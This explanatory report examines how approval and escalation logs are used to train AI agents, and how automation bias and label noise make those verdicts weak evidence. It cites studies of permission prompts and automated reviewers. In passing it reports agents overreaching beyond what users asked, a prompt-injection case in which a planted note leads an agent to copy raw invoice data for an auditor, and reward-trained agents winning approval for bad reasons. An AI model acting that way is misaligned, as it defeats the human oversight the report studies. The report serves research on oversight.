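# Risks of training AI agents on approval and escalation logs

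## What are approval and escalation logs, and how are they used to train agents?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions in other software, such as editing files, sending messages or moving money. Because a wrong action can cause harm, many organisations make the agent ask a person before it takes certain steps. An approval log records each action the agent proposed and whether a human reviewer approved or rejected it. An escalation log records which cases were escalated, meaning passed to a person to decide, and what that person decided. Organisations keep these records for audits and to trace mistakes. Some developers also train the next version of a model on decisions like these, in which case a mistaken approval becomes a training example.

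Take an online shop whose agent handles refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, the order and the returns policy, and proposes an amount. The shop's rules let small refunds go straight through and send larger ones to a reviewer, and the agent can hand over any case it cannot settle. Four entries in the shop's log might look like this:

| | Entry 1: approved | Entry 2: rejected | Entry 3: escalated by the agent | Entry 4: executed without review |
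|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Damaged coffee machine, 42 days after delivery; the policy allows 30 | Headphones bought in a sale | Customer reports an empty parcel; the courier has no record of its weight | Unopened phone case, 5 days after delivery |
| Proposed action | Refund $250 | Refund $129.99, the list price | None; the agent asks for a decision | Refund $18 |
| Verdict | Approved | Rejected: the customer paid $79.99 | Reviewer refunds $90 | None |
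| Time taken | 6 seconds | 2 minutes | 14 minutes | None |
| Reviewer | A | B | A | None |
| Later outcome | Accounts discovers that the card company had already repaid the customer | Reviewer refunds $79.99 by hand | Not recorded | Not recorded |

### What an entry holds and what it leaves out

Real schemas follow much the same outline. Microsoft's *Configure audit workflows for regulated decisions*, a training unit that uses a sample company called Adventure Works, gives each reviewed decision an identifier and four blocks of data: the input, the agent's recommendation with its reasoning and a confidence score, the human review, and the action the system then took. In its example, a long-standing customer wants to return a $249.99 order 42 days after delivery. The agent recommends an exception with a confidence of 0.68, a reviewer approves it with a short comment, and the system schedules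 the refund.

Some of these fields are easy to misread when a developer turns the record into training data. The review duration of 103 minutes in the example is the time between the agent's proposal and the verdict. It includes any time the request waited in a queue, so the reviewer may have spent an hour on the case or five seconds. The outcome is marked "success" because the refund went out, whether or not the shop owed it. If someone later discovers a mistake, the reversal goes into a new record linked to the old one, so a training pipeline that reads only the old record will still count the approval as good.

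Coding agents can produce less detailed logs. Anthropic's monitoring documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes an event for every permission decision, which customers can export to their own monitoring systems. The event records the name of the tool, "accept" or "reject", and a code for where the decision came from. Without that code the decision is almost meaningless, because an "accept" can come from a person who clicked yes or from a setting that allowed the action without anyone reviewing it. The code can also be misleading. In non-interactive sessions, one click on "yes, and don't ask again" makes later matching actions appear in the log as the user's own decisions. Dismissing the prompt without answering counts as a rejection. The command is missing unless the customer switches on detailed logging, and the event has no field for the person's reasons.

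Converting a log into training examples can lose more information. *AgentTune* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that turns one event log into records for training, evaluation and audit, and acknowledges gaps in it. The log records a human turn as an "observation", the same category as a reply from the environment, so reviewer B's remark about the $79.99 would look like any other data the agent had read. When an agent tries several actions before settling on one, the log keeps only that one and omits the discarded attempts, which the paper calls "exactly the negative examples a preference method wants".

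### Four ways to train on the log

To train an agent on the log, a developer must convert the verdicts into a form a learning algorithm can use, such as labels or rewards. A label marks an example with its verdict, here "approved" or "rejected". A reward is a number assigned to an action, and the agent is trained to choose actions with higher rewards.

The simplest use is imitation. The developer keeps only the approved entries and adjusts the model so that in a context like that of entry 1 it becomes more likely to propose what the agent proposed in entry 1. Training lowers the sum of −log π(a | x), where x is the context, a is the approved action and π(a | x) is the probability that the model gives to that action. Lyngkhoi and colleagues use a weighted version of this sum. The agent's own text has a weight of one, its tool calls have a weight of two because a malformed call does more damage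 than clumsy prose, and anything from outside the agent has a weight of zero. Because imitation doesn't use rejections, the model doesn't learn from entry 2 that $129.99 was wrong, and it learns to repeat the double payment in entry 1.

A developer can also train a separate model to predict the verdict. This model takes a context and a proposed action and returns q, the probability of approval. Training lowers −log q for every approved entry and −log(1 − q) for every rejected one, so entry 2 now affects training. The shop could use the predictor to rank several possible refunds before the agent proposes one, or to stop proposals that a reviewer would probably reject. The predictor estimates how likely these particular reviewers are to approve a refund, which is a good guide to whether the refund is right only if the reviewers are usually right.

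In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a reward for each, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. An approval might earn a reward of 1 and a rejection 0. Many algorithms compare each reward with the average. If reviewers approve 90% of proposals, an approval is 0.1 above the average and a rejection is 0.9 below it, so one rejection gets nine times as much weight in training as one approval. The rewards can come from live reviewers or from the predictor just described. Either way, the agent can find actions that nobody showed it, including actions that win approval for bad reasons. Entry 4 has no verdict, so the developer must either leave it out or treat silence as consent.

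The last use of the logs is to teach the agent when to escalate. Machine-learning researchers call it deferral when the model makes this choice. A simple rule is to escalate a case when p × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the agent's proposal is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of a review. With a 10% chance of error, a $250 refund carries an expected loss of $25 and is worth a $5 review, while an $18 refund carries an expected loss of $1.80 and is not. The estimates of p come from the log, and the rule assumes that the reviewer will get the case right. Microsoft's *Build active learning from human feedback*, a companion unit on the same sample company, tells engineers to look for approvals of proposals in which the agent had little confidence, as a sign that the threshold for escalation may be badly set. That is reasonable if the reviewers looked closely.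 But reviewers who approved proposals without checking them would produce the same pattern, and reducing escalations would then be a mistake.

### Rejections as test cases

The companion unit does not go as far as any of these four. Once a month, Adventure Works pulls the rejections from its audit database, keeps those with a clear explanation, and samples 100 of them. Each becomes a test case containing the customer's request, the rejected action and the correct one. Engineers run any new version of the agent's prompt (its standing written instructions) against these tests and do not deploy it if it brings back an old mistake. In the unit's example, the agent kept refunding the list price on discounted goods, as in entry 2, so the engineers added an instruction to refund what the customer had paid.

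This procedure doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. If a reviewer rejected a proposal by mistake, the result is one bad test, which an engineer can read and delete. If the model were retrained on that rejection instead, nobody could locate the mistake among its billions of weights. The test-case method still depends on the reviewers' judgment, because Microsoft treats approved proposals as correct. In its illustrative example of a fictional company, it counts a fall in the rejection rate from 28% to 12% over six months as an improvement in the agent, but reviewers who had simply become less strict would have produced the same fall.

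### Why developers want this data

Records of use come from real tasks and real users, and they cost very little to label. The usual alternative is to pay annotators to compare answers to prompts outside any real conversation. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, argues that such labels reflect annotators' opinions in unnatural settings and grow only as fast as the labelling budget. The researchers used a language model to classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 26.5% of the messages, the user tried again and added feedback, such as a request for more detail. Only 1.25% were praise.

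The researchers trained a small Llama model on this material in two ways. Where a user had given feedback, they had a model rewrite the answer to address it, then trained the Llama model to prefer the rewrite to the original. For requests in general, a reward model used a summary of the user's preferences to score 64 candidate answers, and the Llama model learned to prefer the best to the worst. Human judges preferred the two resulting models to the original model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time, respectively. The raw feedback was poor, however. Training on unfiltered rewrites raised the model's score on the study's user-based test by 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 points when a reward model first removed the bad examples. Learning from pairs also worked better than imitating the better answer alone, which Jin and colleagues attribute to imitation providing no bad examples to learn from. The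 set-up calls for some caution because the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's, so the complaints in the training data follow text that the complaining users never saw.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, while people are using it. After each action, a judge model reads the user's reply or tool output that follows and votes several times on whether the action was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). The majority vote becomes the reward. For example, a repeated question suggests that the user is dissatisfied, while a passing software test suggests success. If the reply also shows what the agent should have done, the judge condenses it into a hint. The agent's model then calculates how probable each token of its original answer would be given the hint, and training moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards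 those values.

In simulations with three users sharing one model, the agent took about 10 sessions on average to fit each user's preferences, meaning that its first reply satisfied the user three sessions in a row. The preferences were shallow. The simulated teaching assistant wanted detailed grading and objected to anything under 100 tokens (perhaps 75 words), and the teacher looked for phrases like "well done!". The result shows that an agent can learn very quickly what its users react to, but the test did not measure whether the grading improved.

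### What companies are known to train on

Both of these studies learn from follow-up messages rather than approvals in the refund shop's sense. Follow-up messages arrive after the agent has answered and often explain what was wrong, whereas an approval is a bare yes given before the action. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) treats a user's edit as evidence that the edited text is better than the draft, without assuming it is the best possible. Ratings are plentiful but noisy because, as Microsoft points out, some customers give an agent a low rating when they dislike the outcome. *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, a commentary from January 2026, argues that developers learn far more from full transcripts of coding sessions than from a thumbs up or down, because users run the code and report what failed.

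Most documented examples of training on acceptance itself come from code editors. Cursor trains its suggestion model on which suggestions users accept and reject, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe rewards drawn from users' responses to Cursor's coding agent. Accepting a line of code is a small approval. None of these documents describes training on a person's yes or no before an agent pays out money, so evidence on that practice has to come from related cases.

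Terms of service are weaker evidence than descriptions of actual training, because they show only what data companies may use. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) allows models to be trained on data from individual users of its Copilot assistant from 24 April 2026, unless they opt out. This data can include outputs that users accepted or modified, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and data generated while they work in a private repository. Anthropic's *Data usage* page allows training on Claude Code sessions from consumer plans if the user has the setting switched on, and the company then keeps the data for five years instead of 30 days. Ratings from its in-session satisfaction survey cannot be used for training. Both companies exclude business customers' data by default, although Anthropic's business customers can choose to contribute theirs. A shop's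 refund log would therefore normally stay out of these two vendors' training data, and the shop itself or a contractor working for it is more likely to train on the log.

Problems with the verdicts carry over into training. When reviewers approve carelessly, bad actions get good labels, as in entry 1. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, makes this more likely. When people review only some actions, cases like entry 4 get no label, so the model learns only from the cases that a rule or the agent itself picked out for a person. Standards also change, so reviewers can approve a refund in March and reject an identical one in June, with nothing in the log to show that the standards changed rather than the agent.

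## Why do people approve actions they should reject?

Reviewer A's quick approval of the double payment looks like automation bias, which means trusting a machine instead of checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit code, describes two kinds of error that this bias causes. People make an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. Reviewer A may have made both, by accepting a wrong recommendation and by not looking for an earlier payment that the agent never mentioned.

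The idea comes from research on aviation, where autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because crews became complacent. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick argued in 1999 that automated cues seem to make people less likely to seek other information or to think hard about what they have. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes the passage. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their account, complacency and bias both result from how people divide their attention. On that view, even a diligent reviewer can miss a bad refund, because people with other work waiting look hardest where they expect trouble, and they don't expect it from an agent whose last 200 proposals were fine.

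### Experiments in medicine

Some of the clearest experiments come from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's verdict with a known diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

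When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

The size of the drop is hard to interpret. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers acknowledged they had not compared these results with those of radiologists working without AI. Some of the drop may therefore come from losing the help of a good suggestion rather than from being misled by a bad one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI system was simulated, so the study measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not to a product they use every day.

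A smaller study from the University of Nottingham did include unaided reading. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious regions. The researchers analysed 60 cases, including 14 in which the tool had missed a cancer. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. The cancers they missed when using the tool were errors of omission, because the tool had left them unmarked.

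Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases (0.44, down from 0.47), and each fixation was slightly shorter. Those changes are small compared with a drop of 32 percentage points, so the readers probably did not just look less. They may also have judged what they saw differently because the tool had raised no alarm. When the tool marked something harmless, however, the readers correctly cleared 39% of such cases, up from 21% without the tool. People have more trouble catching what a tool misses than overruling its false alarms, and a reviewer faces the harder of these tasks when an agent leaves out the one fact that matters.

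Explaining a biased AI model's predictions did little to stop them from misleading clinicians in a study by Sarah Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reported in 2023 that the team had several hundred hospital clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge how likely three possible causes were. The clinicians were 73% accurate without help, 75.9% accurate with predictions from a standard AI model, and 61.7% accurate with predictions from a systematically biased one. The biased model therefore lowered accuracy by about four times as much as the standard model raised it. When the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the biased model's predictions, their accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

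Errors in chatbot advice can also mislead people. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

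Only about 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, and half of the recommendations in the error group were sound. The effect of a wrong recommendation on a doctor who read it was therefore probably well above 14 points. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect doctors from wrong recommendations.

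### Effort, attitudes and the limits of checking

Approving is usually less work than rejecting, especially when a rejection needs an explanation. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of extra work affects people's decisions. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether each figure was correct. All the workers had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, and half also had to type in the right ones.

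The extra typing made people reject less often. They let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. It was 68% with the typing and 66% without, and a fuller statistical model showed no difference. The added effort seems to have made people less willing to object without impairing their judgment. A company that requires a written reason for each rejection but none for an approval should expect a similar shift toward approval in its log.

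Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more than any of the conditions that Beck and colleagues varied. Those who viewed AI favourably overlooked more errors than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, and neither did starting the task with three wrong figures in a row. The kind of error also mattered a lot. Workers caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the reporting rules printed at the bottom of the screen. No group did the task without AI suggestions, so much of that last failure may be due to the difficulty of spotting such errors. Similarly, a refund with the wrong price is easier to catch than one that misapplies the returns policy.

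The evidence that giving reviewers more time helps is weaker than one might expect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that earlier studies had conflicting results on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, and gave them plenty of time. Each participant first saw GPT-4's answer, with a warning that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

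After their research, the participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took any confirmed detail in an answer as support for its conclusion. Participants were right 73% to 74% of the time, while accepting every answer without checking would have scored 75%. Ten other people, who used only web searches and never saw the model's answers, also averaged 73%. That group was small, but its result suggests that the research had some value on its own, though it did little good once people had the model's answer.

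In an earlier experiment in the same paper, with 192 participants, those who read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it were more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong. Overall accuracy did not improve. An approval screen normally shows only the agent's case for its own proposal.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

A developer using a coding agent may answer dozens of permission prompts in an afternoon, whereas a doctor reading mammograms makes one skilled judgment per patient. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a controlled study of such prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission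 prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, a feature in which a second model checks each action in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only 6 that auto mode had let through, and neither would have stopped the remaining 110. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

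Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the most obvious explanation, but the late group may also have contained more hasty people to begin with, because testers who click through quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random. The decline also occurred within single sessions, which is different from a change in someone's standards over months.

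With more than a thousand testers, sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. The larger doubt is whether the testers behaved as people do at work. Their own projects were not at stake, and they could reasonably assume that a bad command would do no lasting damage, which would make them refuse less often. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect. Anthropic was also justifying its decision, announced in the same article, to make auto mode the default for many customers. The article does not state how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the study does not show how well they distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones.

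The 89% figure should also be read with caution, because the commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. Auto mode missed 17% of them. The post calls switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who was already checking every action carefully.

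Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

### What a high approval rate can hide

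Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 10 of every 1,000 prompts were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Real users reject 30 in 1,000, and those 30 could include all 10 harmful actions or none of them. At the rate people rejected harmful actions in Anthropic's experiment, they would include one or two. The approval rate would be 97% in all these cases, so it can't show how carefully users review prompts.

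The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, which is good evidence that they do not approve whatever appears on the screen. A plan is written in ordinary language, comes up less often and concerns what the user wants done, which the user knows best. It is less clear that people are better at spotting danger in a plan, since many of the rejections may mean only that the user preferred another approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey, reports that how closely software practitioners monitored an agent varied with how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how tired or short of time they were.

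People often refuse when prompts are readable and questionable actions are common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action spent about eight seconds on each and approved 96 of the 238 requests that went too far, or 40.3%.

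The participants were selective. Only 20.6% allowed the agent to post publicly that the user was travelling, while 88.2% let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counts the call as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but most participants evidently saw it as helpful or harmless. Some approvals that a researcher scores as mistakes are disagreements about what an agent may do. In another group, an automated reviewer handled 8 of the 18 actions, and participants, left with 10 prompts, approved 46.1% of the same seven actions. Fewer prompts did not make people stricter, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

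Sometimes the prompt leaves out information the reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the tool is allowed, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

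The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious, and assigned 20 people to each of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
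| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would bring about | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which means many of the approvals on the first screen were not careless. The effect of the last step, from the log to the rearranged facts, is uncertain because the statistical range runs from a large benefit to a slight harm. With better screens, reviewers also took about twice as long and rejected slightly more harmless requests. Even with the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

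Reports from actual use suggest that people approve harmful actions both because they lack information and because they tire of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling users' files and attributed 105 of them partly to user review. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A user who approves a short command that runs a setup script, for instance, also approves whatever the script contains. In 80, the user had switched to a mode that approves everything automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

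With basic prompts, people refused 45% of the unsafe requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues, about 60% of the excessive ones in Yan's, and 13.6% of the planted commands in Anthropic's. The studies differ in their participants, tasks and definitions of a bad action, so no single factor explains the gap. One likely cause is how often bad actions appeared. They made up half of the requests in the first study and more than a third in the second, while Anthropic's testers encountered only one planted command in a session. Hossain and colleagues warn that when violations are rare, habit becomes the main risk. Bad proposals are presumably rare in most working logs too, so reviewers may well catch a smaller share than the volunteers did, unless having their own money or files at stake makes them more careful.

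## How much does an approval tell the learner?

A verdict is evidence about an action, and its strength depends on how differently reviewers treat good and bad actions. If they approved both equally often, an approval would tell a model nothing. Bayes' rule gives the exact effect:

odds of danger after the verdict = odds before × (chance of that verdict for a dangerous action ÷ chance of that verdict for a routine one)

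Claude Code supplies numbers for an example. Testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and users approve 97% of prompts in ordinary use. Assume that 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous. A million commands would then divide like this:

| | Dangerous | Routine | Dangerous per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1.00 |
| Approved | 864 | 969,030 | 0.89 |
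| Rejected | 136 | 29,970 | 4.5 |

An approval multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by 0.864 ÷ 0.97, or 0.89, so it barely lowers them. A rejection multiplies them by 0.136 ÷ 0.03, or about 4.5, but only about 1 in 220 rejected commands is dangerous.

The example combines figures from two settings and assumes a base rate. Changing the base rate would not change the two multipliers. If 1 command in 100 were dangerous, for instance, about 1 in 23 rejected commands would be dangerous. Combining the settings matters more, because nobody knows how often the testers approved routine commands. If they refused 13.6% of routine commands too, their verdicts carried no information about danger. But if real users refuse half of all dangerous commands because their own files are at stake, an approved command would be about half as likely to be dangerous as the average command.

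In the example, filtering a log for approved actions removes few of the dangerous ones. A developer who trains only on approved commands discards 30,106 commands to remove 136 dangerous ones, and keeps the other 864 dangerous ones. Approvals that come from a setting are even less informative. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Such a rule accepts any command that matches it, so the multiplier is exactly 1.

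Logs also combine approvals from reviewers who read carefully and reviewers who skim. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of respondents believed they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them. A careful reader's approval is better evidence and deserves more weight, but an ordinary log does not record how carefully the reviewer read the request.

### What rejections are about

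More careful reviewers would improve the approvals much more than the rejections. Suppose reviewers refused 90% of dangerous commands and still refused 3% of routine ones. Approved commands would then be about a tenth as likely to be dangerous as commands overall. But reviewers would still reject 33 routine commands for every dangerous one, because routine commands are so common.

Most rejections are about something other than danger. This matters most in reinforcement learning that compares each reward with the average, because at 97% approval, one rejection influences the agent about 32 times as much as one approval.

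Software projects can reject an agent's work for reasons other than its mistakes. Coding agents submit pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers either merge or reject. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* In 35.7% they found a clear failure by the agent, such as a failed test. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as being duplicates or going stale, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. The share of clear failures also differed between coding agents, at 47.8% for OpenAI's Codex and 24.2% for Devin, so a rejection means different things depending on where the agent works.

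The share of real errors looks even smaller in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which sorts 600 rejected pull requests. Problems in the code account for 22% of them, and incorrect implementations for only 3%. The largest group never received a meaningful human review. Peralta and colleagues left out pull requests without any human comment, which probably explains part of the difference. Some rejections don't come from a person. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) describes a pull request that ended when Devin itself announced that it was closing the request for inactivity.

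A merge can also be a misleading signal of the agent's work. Peralta and colleagues examined 364 merged requests and found that a reviewer had added commits before merging in 7.7% of them. In a log of outcomes, the repaired version would count as the agent's work.

People also stop agents because of timing or because they have changed their minds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. In 32%, the user supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19%, the user had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, has a category for "mind changers", who change the goal partway through.

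A rejection at the refund shop can have the same effect as an interruption, though the two are not quite the same. If the agent correctly proposes a refund and the customer then asks for an exchange instead, the reviewer will reject the refund. Training on that rejection makes the agent less likely to offer the next customer a refund that is due.

### Three kinds of label error

Whether more data can overcome wrong labels depends on where the errors fall. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) describes the possibilities using ρ, the chance that a label is wrong.

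If errors are random, ρ is the same for every case, as when a reviewer clicks the wrong button once in 20 times. If errors depend on the true class, ρ has one value for good actions and another for bad ones, as in the Claude Code example, where verdicts were wrong on 86.4% of dangerous commands and 3% of routine ones. If errors depend on how the action looks, ρ also varies from case to case. For example, a reviewer may catch a wrong price every time but miss a double payment that the agent has not mentioned.

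Real errors usually depend on how a case looks. A statistical test in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (2020) indicates that errors in real datasets are unlikely to depend on the class alone. The company-report experiment by Beck and colleagues supports this, since workers caught some kinds of wrong figure far more often than others. Approvals also depend on who reviews the case. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports that accepted suggestions tend to come from developers and projects with a history of accepting more, and from older versions of the editor. If the shop's most lenient reviewer handles all the electronics, a model trained on the log will underestimate the risk of electronics refunds.

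Suppose two shops each use a model that judges each kind of refund by the majority of past verdicts on it, and that 20% of the verdicts in each shop are wrong. In the first shop, the errors are random. In the second, reviewers make no mistakes on three-quarters of refunds, but the remaining quarter are hidden double payments, and reviewers wrongly approve 80% of those. The table gives the chance that the majority verdict is wrong.

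| Verdicts on this kind of refund | Random errors, any refund | Appearance-dependent errors, hidden double payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 99.96% |

The model soon gets almost everything right if the label errors are random. If the errors depend on appearance, more data reinforces its tendency to accept double payments, and it ends up wrong on a quarter of all refunds, although only a fifth of the labels were wrong.

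The calculation also generously assumes that verdicts are independent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies on errors in automated rewards, cites a finding that nine leading language models acting as judges together provide only about as much information as two independent votes. Verdicts from reviewers who share training and habits may also not be independent.

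Errors that depend only on the true class are a middle case. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) proved that a model can still learn the right distinction if the error rates for the two classes add up to less than 1. In the Claude Code example they add up to 0.894, just under the limit. Even with plenty of data, though, a model that looks for majority approval would pass every command, because reviewers approve even the dangerous ones 86.4% of the time. By the paper's formula, the cut-off has to rise from 50% to 91.7%, so that the model treats a kind of command as dangerous if reviewers approve it less than 91.7% of the time.

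To set the cut-off, a developer must know the error rates or find a good substitute by testing. The sampling error in the paper's guarantee also grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.894), or about 9.4, and offsetting that increase takes roughly 89 times as many examples.

The result is less hopeful for errors that depend on appearance. Im and Grigas prove that a model trained on labels with such errors has an error rate at most 3ρ + 4G(n) higher than the best available model's. Here ρ is an upper limit on the sum of the two label error rates, n is the number of examples, and G(n) is a sampling error. As n grows, G(n) shrinks towards zero while 3ρ stays the same. This is a worst-case limit, but they also prove that no method can always remove the remaining error without some correct labels or strong extra assumptions.

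There are exceptions. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that the best classifier stays the same if error rates vary with the case but are equal for good and bad actions. Reviewers may then guess more often on confusing refunds, and the majority will still be right as long as each reviewer is right more than half the time. Under broader conditions, the labels still rank cases correctly from most to least likely to be good, even though the probabilities are off. That would help a shop that only wants to know which refunds to check first. The ranking fails if a bad refund with a well-written explanation gets approved more often than a good refund with a clumsy one.

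The location of the errors can matter more than their number. According to *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022), wrong labels do the most damage when they cluster far from the true dividing line, even if they are few. Disagreement over a return that arrives one day late is fairly harmless compared with consistent approval of double payments.

### How noisy is feedback from users?

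In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether noisy reactions are useful for training chatbots. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to favour answers that users had praised and avoid those that drew complaints. Vicuna's score on a test of difficult requests fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on one set of conversations, and to 24.3 after training on another. Mistral mostly improved.

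Praise was a poor guide in one of the two collections. Many of the praised answers came from conversations in which users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it for going along. A positive label on such an answer correctly records the user's satisfaction, but it is attached to behavior the developer doesn't want the model to learn.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that feedback is much more useful than such results suggest. They asked models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. On real conversations, a large model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it, and a small model fixed it 53% of the time with the complaint and 26% without it. Their automated scoring agreed only weakly with human checks on these conversations, but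 it agreed well on answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged, where complaints also helped. They argue that earlier work undervalued feedback because the language models used as judges often preferred the answer that had not fixed the problem.

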